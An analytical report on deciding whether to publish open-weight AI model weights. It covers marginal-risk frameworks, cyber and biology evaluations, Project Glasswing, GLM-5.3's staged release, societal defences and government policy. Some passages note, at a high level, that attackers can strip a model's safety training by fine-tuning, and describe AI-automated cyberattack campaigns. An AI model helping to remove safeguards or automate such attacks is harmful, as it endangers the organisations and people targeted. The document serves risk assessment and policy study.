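Irregular counted an attack as completed if the model managed it at least once. This is a sensible way to find the limits of a model's ability, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed. If a model succeeds once in ten tries, an attacker practising on their own computers can keep trying until it works, but a company that notices the first few attempts might lock the attacker out before one succeeds.

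Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, and added that defenders can use the same capabilities. The first claim is a reasonable inference from the scores, but the weak safeguards probably matter less than Fasano and colleagues suggest, because even strong ones would not have lasted long once people could modify the weights.

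### A comparison that keeps moving

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, criticises OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss. They write that the approach may seem sensible, but that it relied on "a moving target", used the company's internal framework and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

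Two of the three rival open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still making its comparison. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so the external biology tests included only the third.

In 2026, the strongest open-weight model changed more quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 had outperformed it on cyber tasks, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. In early July, a developer whose model scored 50 on ExploitBench would have had about twice GLM-5.2's score, and publishing the weights would have added a great deal. By September, GLM-5.3 was ahead, and the developer could have described the addition from the same model as negligible.

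The choice of test can also change a model's estimated lag by months. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. AISI reached the same conclusion for short, narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. An assessor who tests whole attacks would therefore place the model three months further behind than one who tests separate skills.

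The complaint about oversight is partly fair. SecureBio tested gpt-oss, and METR and other outside groups gave OpenAI feedback, but none of them had to approve the release. OpenAI itself set the threshold and judged whether the model had passed it.

Everyone's assessment is worse when rival developers don't publish their test results. If DeepSeek had published a worst-case test of R1, OpenAI could have compared its own worst-case results with DeepSeek's. OpenAI had to test the rival models itself, and it lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. A company that publishes nothing also benefits, because other developers can cite its model as part of the existing risk while nobody knows how dangerous that model could become after further training.

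### Whether anyone measured the defences

None of these comparisons includes a measured success rate for society's defences. The closest is a passage in the gpt-oss study, where Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the hardest hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for well-resourced attackers working in private, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. That judgement is sensible, but they did not test it on a defended network or estimate how many tries a typical company would notice.

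The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included none of the defences. Volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so they did not have to get an order past a DNA supplier or explain their work to a colleague. This was the right design for measuring skill. To estimate misuse, an assessor would have to combine the result with the success rates of screening and laboratory oversight, but nobody has published those rates.

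Thinking Machines came closest to recognising the gap. Its framework covers both the safety of the model and the readiness of the "ecosystem" for its release. The company describes readiness as layers of defence, such as companies that patch early or catch attacks in progress. But all three kinds of evidence it gives for Inkling are about the model, and it lists how to measure readiness as an open question.

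These developers have largely skipped the third step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework, existing defences, and gone straight to the fourth. Sometimes this does little damage. If a new model is no more useful to an attacker than the best public weights, including in cost and ease of use, it adds almost no risk, whether the defences stop 10 per cent of attacks or 99 per cent. This is the strongest argument for releasing a model like Inkling.

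The omission matters much more when the new model is somewhat better. Suppose it scores four points higher than the best public model at writing phishing emails. The effect of that gain depends on the mail filter. If the filter mainly checks links and senders, it may stop as many emails as before. If it relies on spotting clumsy wording, the share it stops might fall from 99 to 98 per cent, which would double the number that get through.

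Comparing only model scores can also overstate the risk of a release. A large jump in a model's score might lead to little extra harm if a strong defence protects potential victims. A developer who relied on the scores might withhold a useful model unnecessarily, when measuring the defence could have given them a good case for releasing it.

OpenAI's tests support the claim that gpt-oss added little biological capability to what people could already download in August 2025. The claim of "limited" net new harm is broader, because harm also depends on how many people use the model, how cheaply they can run it and what stops them from misusing it.

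## Allowing for defences that change after release

Testing a defence before releasing a model shows how well it works at that moment, but people may use the weights for years. In that time, attackers change their methods and make more attempts, while defenders improve their tools. Suppose a filter faces 1,000 attempts a month and stops 95 per cent of them when the model is released. If nothing changed, 600 attempts would get through in the first year. Now suppose attackers gradually learn to evade the filter, so its success rate drops by one percentage point a month until an update restores it to 95 per cent. Then 900 attempts would get through in the first year if its makers updated it every six months, and 720 if they updated it every three.

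A test on release day would give 95 per cent in all three cases. Once the weights are public, all adaptation has to happen in the defences outside the model.

### Ease of defending against new risks

The fifth step of the 2024 framework is to assess how well defences could change after a model's release. Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions for the two misuse vectors they worked through.

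Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to adapt well in their example of automated searches for software flaws. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzing tool cover more code, and Google had added one to its malware detection service to explain what suspicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues also thought that analysing warning signs at machine speed would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems. They were much less hopeful about sexual images made without consent, because many of the image generators ran on an iPhone or a MacBook and nobody could realistically stop those generators from spreading.

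Their assessment that cyber risk was low depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in them, a condition that events in 2026 tested.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this "differential access", which means giving selected defenders a capability before other people get it. This arrangement is close to the one assumed in the 2024 verdict.

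Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of one. On exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on the search, and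 older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more dismissive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on finding flaws but not on exploits, where the improvement was large.

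Schneier also noticed that almost nobody had fixed the flaws. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get to fix a flaw before it is published, and that some patches appear without an announcement. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of an overloaded system. Some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

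The problem had not been solved months later. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examines Anthropic's public ledger as of November 2. The ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

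Project Glasswing certainly led to more fixes than the 217 that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents as its total, because Mozilla alone fixed more than that. The ledger appears to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source projects. It also marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates of flaws that others had reported, and maintainers have presumably fixed some of those. Even with a generous allowance for these uncounted fixes, defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them.

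Companies seem to do better with their own code. Anthropic says its business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. So early access most helped defenders with staff to act on the results. The 2024 verdict assumed that defenders would have good tools and invest in them, but finding flaws is of limited use to a project with nobody free to fix them.

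### How soon open models caught up

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts.

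Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest US models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. In a separate test with 41 browser flaws, it never wrote an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they liked, while the strongest models did so for about 20. Measuring the interval only by when an open model first completed the network attack would give less than four months, which is too short for the capability as a whole.

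A better estimate comes from AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three harder networks. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and almost seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot had published the weights of one after five months.

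On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of automated attack campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI.) The attackers used AI to speed up several stages of a break-in, from studying the target to stealing data. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

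The FBI gave no count of attacks or failures and did not say which models the attackers used, so its warning can't show how much open weights contributed. The NCSC, however, had said in November that attackers were using both open models and resold access to hosted ones. The 2024 verdict rested partly on a lack of evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws. The FBI's warning undermines that basis, because criminals now automate much more than that search, whichever models they use.

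Defenders had better tools than most attackers for part of 2026, as Kapoor and colleagues had assumed. But only a small group had the best tool, and their lead over anyone able to run a large open model lasted about seven months.

### The interval as time to prepare

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time", in which those with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In July, AISI estimated the gap for cyberattack skills at four to seven months. A month earlier, an AISI official had suggested five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

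The table compares AISI's estimate with how long some defences take. The figures for laws and screening each come from a single case, because averages like those for patching are hard to find.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Open models match closed ones on cyberattack skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 2 weeks on average |
| Usual wait before publishing a flaw | 90 days |
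| About 90 per cent of devices have a fix after its release | 4 months |
| The new US policy on DNA screening takes full effect | 11 months |
| Congress considers the January 2026 biosecurity bill | Over 9 months, and not law by November 12 |

Patching just about fits into the interval. If a maintainer needs two weeks to write a fix and most devices have it four months later, the process takes about four and a half months, or about seven if the maintainer needs the full 90 days. At the end, one device in ten may still lack the fix, long after criminals have working attack code. The two-week average is probably too low, since it presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet.

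Laws and screening rules take longer to put in place than open models take to match closed ones, at least in these cases. A legislature that waits for a closed model to show a dangerous skill will probably still be debating when an open model acquires it. But AISI's estimate covers only cyberattacks, and AISI warns against applying it to other skills. An open model might take more or less time to match a closed one in biology.

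The capability gap between closed and open-weight models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models that are four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. If progress stays that fast, defenders will have the same few months to prepare for a larger increase in capability each time.

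Several proposals aim to make better use of the interval. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) recommends giving defenders early access that attackers do not have. Thinking Machines Lab suggests also letting trusted defenders fine-tune a hosted model, so they can build their own detection tools before its developer considers publishing the weights. It wants these stages to move quickly, because what defenders learn from an old model may not help against a new one.

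Anthropic has widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it expanded a separate programme for vetted security professionals, described in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The programme's defensive tier, its most restricted, allows work such as investigating break-ins, while its attack-testing tier also allows authorised attacks on a client's systems. In a test with 50 attack tasks, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for users outside the programme, 46 for users in the defensive tier and none for users in the attack-testing tier.

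Such tiers let a company offer defensive help without offering all of the model's capabilities, but only while it hosts the model. They have also reached few people so far. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Project Glasswing had only about 200 members after the June expansion. Those members maintain software that many others use, so their fixes protect far more than 200 organisations if the others install them.

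### Whether open weights help defenders or attackers more

People who expect open-weight models to favour defenders point out that defenders can run them on their own systems, adapt them and avoid depending on a few companies. Tse and colleagues argue that this speeds up the response to attacks. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in at the company when hosted models would not help. Governments can also interrupt access to hosted models. According to Anthropic, the US issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

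There is some evidence that open models are good enough for this work. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the winners of a US government contest to automatically find and fix software flaws had fine-tuned a model for the task. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Open models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both volunteer projects and criminals could afford to scan code for flaws at the lower prices.

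The opposing argument is that defenders have more to do than attackers, since they must find each flaw, write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. Guo and colleagues conclude from a review of research and reported attacks that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term. They found that AI had influenced attack more than defence, and that defenders had made little use of it to sort and repair flaws. They think a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this.

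Some of their 2025 review is out of date. At the time, most AI-driven attacks on software had happened only in research, whereas scams and other attacks on people were already common. But Project Glasswing supports their point about repair. AI can write patches as well as find flaws, though The Hacker News warns that AI-written patches can introduce new problems.

So far, few attackers seem to have used the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks using only two of them. This suggests that many of the flaws were not very useful to criminals, or that the fixes came in time. It is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that remain unpublished, which someone with a capable open model could now look for.

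None of this evidence measures the net effect of open weights. Project Glasswing used a hosted model, and Guo and colleagues studied AI in general. The effect probably differs between defenders. A company with a security team can scan its private code and fix what it finds, while attackers cannot see that code. In an open-source project run by two volunteers, attackers can scan the same code with the same model, and may exploit a flaw before the volunteers have time to fix it. A release assessment that treats defenders as one group will miss this difference.

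A newly released open-weight model will find fewer exploitable flaws if maintainers have already used a stronger closed model to find and repair the worst ones. That early access helps much less if they have found the flaws but not yet repaired them.

### What developers can see after release

Tse and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature method for monitoring open models after release. They suggest combining several indirect signals.

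After release, people share modified versions of a model on public sites. A developer can check whether someone has posted a version without safeguards and how often people download it. Researchers are also working on hidden marks in the weights that would help trace a modified version back to the original, though users can remove these marks with some effort. Download sites don't reliably carry a model's usage restrictions over to modified copies, so later users may never see them.

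Companies that run open models for customers can see more of how the models are used by checking their records of requests and accounts. But a criminal who wants privacy has good reason to avoid these companies.

Abuse of similar hosted models is another clue to how open models are being misused. If criminals start using hosted models for a new kind of fraud, others are probably trying it with open ones. The comparison can mislead, because people who use hosted models may be less skilled than those who run their own. A successful ban can also move abusers to open models, in which case the hosting company would record less misuse while the total stayed the same.

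Incident reports record actual harm but seldom identify the model used. The FBI lists signs of an AI-driven attack, such as very fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests, but either an open or a hosted model could produce them.

The attack software is sometimes easier to count. The FBI's warning centres on ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI to test a network's security by attacking it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals were misusing it within weeks of its release in July, and that it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the count does not measure crime, but it shows how little a takedown can achieve once people have copies. A developer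 who tried to withdraw published weights would face the same problem.

Even this kind of count gets less reliable as attackers react. The FBI says ARTEX traffic may contain the tool's name, but attackers can change that label. A fall in detected use could mean that there are fewer attacks or that attackers are hiding them better.

### When to assess a model again

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training data, training methods, design, ability to use tools or form of release. They give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of why an old assessment may not be enough. Its stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if someone got past its safeguards, and further training could weaken those safeguards.

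These triggers mostly concern the developer's own changes, but a published model can become more dangerous even if the developer changes nothing. Somebody else may connect it to a tool like ARTEX, find a better way to fine-tune it or share a version that runs on cheaper computers. A defence that the original assessment relied on may get worse. If a developer approved a release because banks were stopping most scam payments, a sharp fall in the share they stop is a good reason to reassess the release.

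Guo and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, with regularly updated tests and repeated assessments of marginal risk. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases has changed the level of risk at which a release is acceptable, but do not say how often. At AISI's February rate, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete grows by a little over half in three months and nearly sixfold in a year, so an annual review would often come too late.

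If a review finds that a published model is too dangerous, the developer has few options. Tse and colleagues say the response must then come from others. Download sites can remove copies, hosting companies can check their customers or stop offering the model, and defenders can prepare for the attacks it makes easier. The finding can also change how the developer treats its next model.

A developer that has not yet published a model's weights can use a new assessment to decide whether to release them or keep withholding them. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. For instance, a developer might withhold a model because too many organisations have not patched the flaws it can exploit, then test it again once they have.

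## Reaching a release decision

The last of the six steps in Kapoor and colleagues' framework is to list uncertainties and assumptions, so an analyst can finish all six and still not know whether to publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and describe three limits of the framework.

The framework cannot weigh the added benefits of a release against the added risk, and it leaves out what people lose if the developer withholds the model. Suppose a developer expects an open model to save hospitals £10 million a year and to lead to 500 extra frauds. The framework helps to check the fraud estimate but does not account for the £10 million. The benefits are also hard to measure. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what open weights are worth to the economy. They used related figures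 instead, such as an estimate that ordinary open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to GDP in the long run.

The framework also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. An analyst can list the defences against phishing or malware, but not those against a misuse that nobody has imagined.

Finally, the framework counts defences run by many separate organisations, but using it doesn't ensure that they work together. To reduce sexual images made without consent, for example, the developer of an image model would need to coordinate with social media companies and with sites such as Civitai, where people share customised models. An analyst can point out that need, but somebody still has to persuade the companies to cooperate.

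### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues go further and turn the findings into a decision. They ask developers to consider four things together:

- The deployment environment is where and how people will use the model, including any rules or oversight that apply there.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from the four tiers of attacker described earlier to an honest user who makes a mistake.
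- The enabling capability is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
- Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three factors determine society's exposure to harm, and resilience determines how much of that exposure it can absorb. A release becomes unacceptable when exposure exceeds resilience. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release when few DNA suppliers screen their orders, but acceptable a few years later when nearly all of them do.

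The result puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that somebody has modified for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and download sites add safeguards | Restrict the release or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" in a field such as cyberattacks or biology | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

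The yellow zone differs most from its equivalent for hosted models because publishing the weights removes most of the safeguards a hosting company would use there. Safety training remains, but attackers can undo it with a few harmful examples, which they can get the model to write. Tse and colleagues therefore want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

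The framework has no formula or score for reaching a decision. It calls for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, and allows developers with different tolerance for risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. That is reasonable, because the four dimensions affect each other and nobody has good numbers for resilience. But two assessors could agree on every test result and still choose different zones if only one of them trusts the banks' fraud checks, and an outsider couldn't show that either had applied the framework wrongly.

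Tse and colleagues also scale the amount of checking to how a model compares with the best closed models, which fits poorly with the zones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light checks. But the best closed models can improve while society's defences do not. An open model could then be far enough below them to need only light checks, yet still be more than those defences can handle.

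### The staged release of GLM-5.3

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, one of the two organisations that wrote the framework. KIberblick reports that Z.AI announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model was good at finding security flaws. After vetted security partners tested it, Z.AI widened access through its own servers, then published the weights on August 28.

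GLM-5.3 seems to have received yellow-zone treatment, although Tse and colleagues don't assign it to a zone. They finished their framework after the model's release, since the framework cites a document from September 14. GLM-5.3 illustrates the framework but doesn't show whether using it would change a developer's release decision.

It is also unclear how intensive an evaluation the framework would have required. According to Z.AI's own model card, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than the closed models at finding flaws, which would call for the most intensive evaluation. But it was well below the frontier on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting flaws, where it completed 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293.

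A developer can run tests and strengthen some refusals in two weeks, but defenders need far longer to prepare because installing security fixes can take months. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, a much weaker model, in stages.

A short stage can still help with the unknown risks that the 2024 framework leaves out. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as a way for a developer to watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before full release. However, vetted partners are unlikely to commit fraud, so their tests may reveal a surprising capability but much less about how criminals would use it.

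Few developers have reported even this much. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports of 16 widely used or frequently misused open models, including Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5. Some developers may have staged a release without reporting it, but the GLM-5.3 delay seems to have been a real change for Z.AI.

Zixuan Li of Z.AI said that GLM-5.3's licence lets anyone run and fine-tune the model and sell services based on it, but requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering it to outside customers. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but not small hosting companies that have neither. A criminal with a private copy would ignore it.

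Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication. Hugging Face has since recorded about 410,000 downloads of the model in a single month, and lists 37 compressed versions of it. Many of those downloads will be repeats by the same companies, but there are still too many copies to recall.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Brockman helps to run a competitor, but his warning may still be right, and two weeks of private testing could not have established whether it is.

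Staging also lets outsiders test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot AI had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when AISI and CAISI reported their joint tests of the model's hacking skills. By contrast, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the weights came out. Moonshot had no apparent obligation to act on the results, but it could have done so while the weights were still private.

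### Two questions and a set of tiers

Thinking Machines Lab bases the decision on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready. The first question covers which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it and what happens if somebody removes its guardrails. The second covers the defences around the model. The company wants developers to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and to use what they learn from one release to plan the next. Options short of publication include monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders.

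The company also says that every staged release involves a conflict, because defenders need to work with capable models to build defences against them, but each time a developer widens access, more people can misuse the model.

The two questions largely overlap with the four dimensions. The main difference is that Thinking Machines asks about the defences separately, while Tse and colleagues include them in a single threshold. A separate question is harder to overlook, though Thinking Machines still approved Inkling on evidence about the model alone. Asking separately also leaves it unclear which option the evidence supports when there is hardly any evidence about the defences, as is usually the case.

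Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which developers could release a model more openly the more safety they demonstrate. Most models could remain fully open. The weights of a frontier model that crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might not be safe to open at any tier.

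For the evidence behind a release decision, Özcan and colleagues point to AISI's work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that starts with a precise claim, such as "this model doesn't help novices make a nerve agent", and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it. A safety case would force a developer who relies on a defence to say so and show that it works. Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds between the tiers in their proposal to government institutes and experts, so the proposal has no numerical rule.

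Weights shared through the verified-researcher tier can leak. Meta released LLaMA in a similar way in 2023, and its weights soon leaked. A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers never get a copy of the weights, but they also can't do everything that open weights allow. Özcan and colleagues also admit that these systems cost money to build and run. A small developer may find it much cheaper to publish everything or nothing.

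### What governments require

US President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department for a report on the benefits and risks of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024, advising the government to collect evidence and monitor the risks, but not to restrict open weights for the time being. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

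In June 2026 Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. On August 4 the White House showed AI companies the framework for these voluntary reviews. The framework asks companies to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that draws on US media.

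The framework exempts American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported. 新华网 adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities jump. A review held after the weights are public can't reverse that release, though it can inform later decisions. The framework also leaves out Chinese models, which include the most capable open-weight ones.

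The public can't check the details of the White House framework for testing AI models. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* that it was still secret in September.

US policy may change again. In mid-August Axios wrote that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. A few days later, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security left out open weights, and that the White House science office had yet to deliver its plan for AI. On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the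 Business Software Alliance was lobbying to protect open weights, partly because they lower the cost of AI. Software companies would benefit from lower costs, but so would many of their customers.

The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules, though its AI Act partly exempts open models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls for model evaluations, adversarial tests, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity from developers whose open models pose systemic risks. Anyone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its risks takes on a developer's duties for the new version. Özcan and colleagues add that the Code puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning later users about the risks, because a developer can hardly monitor an open model after release.

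In China, the 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they dealt mainly with issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends, but does not require, that developers and open-source communities agree on rules for disclosing risks, name prohibited uses and make clear who is responsible for security.

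None of the three governments appears to require a developer to assess existing defences before publishing weights. The EU comes closest because it expects developers to evaluate systemic risk, and those evaluations could cover existing defences. But the duties that Tse and colleagues list all concern the model, its security or incidents after release, so a developer could apparently meet them all without checking, for example, how many DNA suppliers screen their orders.

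### Who has to prove their case

When nobody has measured how well a defence works, the release decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues place it on the developer. They argue that a developer should publish a model only when there is credible evidence that somebody can effectively mitigate the risks. Nobody can undo a release, and the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that the models are safe. If governments wait for clear evidence of harm, dangerous copies will already be in circulation by the time they get it. The developer also knows the model best and gains the most from releasing it.

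The opposing argument is that people who want to restrict a model should show that it would do harm. Kapoor and colleagues' review gives this argument some support. Most of the studies they examined did not show that open models increase the risk, and they warn against assuming that a hosted release is inherently safer. Withholding a model also disadvantages groups such as researchers who need the weights and hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company. For biological weapons, a success rate may never exist, so demanding proof could block every capable model indefinitely, including harmless ones.

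Developers cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, but they can always publish later. This is a strong reason to delay when evidence about defences is missing, but a weaker reason never to publish, because that evidence may never arrive. The size of the possible harm matters too. If a developer wrongly trusts a spam filter, some people will lose money before its makers improve it, but wrongly trusting DNA screening could contribute to a pandemic.

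Tse and colleagues take a position between the two. They want developers to treat risk estimates for open models as more uncertain than those for hosted ones, and to set stricter thresholds, but they don't ask for proof of safety. This puts most of the burden on developers but keeps it possible to meet.

### Relying on defences that others pay for

A developer that counts banks' fraud checks as a reason to publish a model is relying on a defence it doesn't run or pay for. This is partly unavoidable, because an AI company can't screen DNA orders or hold suspicious payments, and the organisations that do so would need these defences even if no AI model existed. An assessment that ignored them would exaggerate the risk, which is why the 2024 framework includes them. Thinking Machines' question about the ecosystem would also make no sense without them.

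A release can make a defence more expensive even if the defence still works perfectly. Suppose a new model leads to 10,000 extra suspicious payments a year, and banks stop them all by spending £50 to check each one. The success rate is 100 per cent and the marginal risk of fraud is zero, but the banks have spent another £500,000 without being asked whether they agreed to it. Volunteers who maintain open-source software and police who sort through abuse images are in a worse position, because they have no customers to charge for the extra work. They may fall behind, and then the success rate in the developer's assessment would no longer be accurate.

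Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model. They want developers to say which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they leave to others. That would help a company that builds an app on the model, but not a bank that never chose to use it. Tse and colleagues also treat who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to cause harm as an open question.

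Some developers contribute to the defences. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400. Such scanning is useful, but as with Project Glasswing, finding more flaws doesn't by itself give maintainers more time to fix them.

Özcan and colleagues want governments to invest in resilience too. That is easy to justify for defences such as hospitals and disease surveillance, which also protect people from harms unrelated to AI. But taxpayers would cover part of the cost of releases that private companies choose to make.

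### When weights reach every country

Tse and colleagues write that a model's risk depends on the resilience of "the receiving society". When a developer publishes a model's weights, the receiving society is every society with internet access. British banks reimburse many fraud victims and publish how much fraud they stop. A developer can learn very little from their figures about a country where banks do neither.

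Imagine that a release leads to 100 extra fraud attempts in each of two countries. Banks stop 90 per cent of them in the first country and 40 per cent in the second, so 70 of the 200 succeed. A developer who applied the first country's rate to both would predict only 20. If the criminals noticed the difference and made all 200 attempts in the second country, 120 would succeed.

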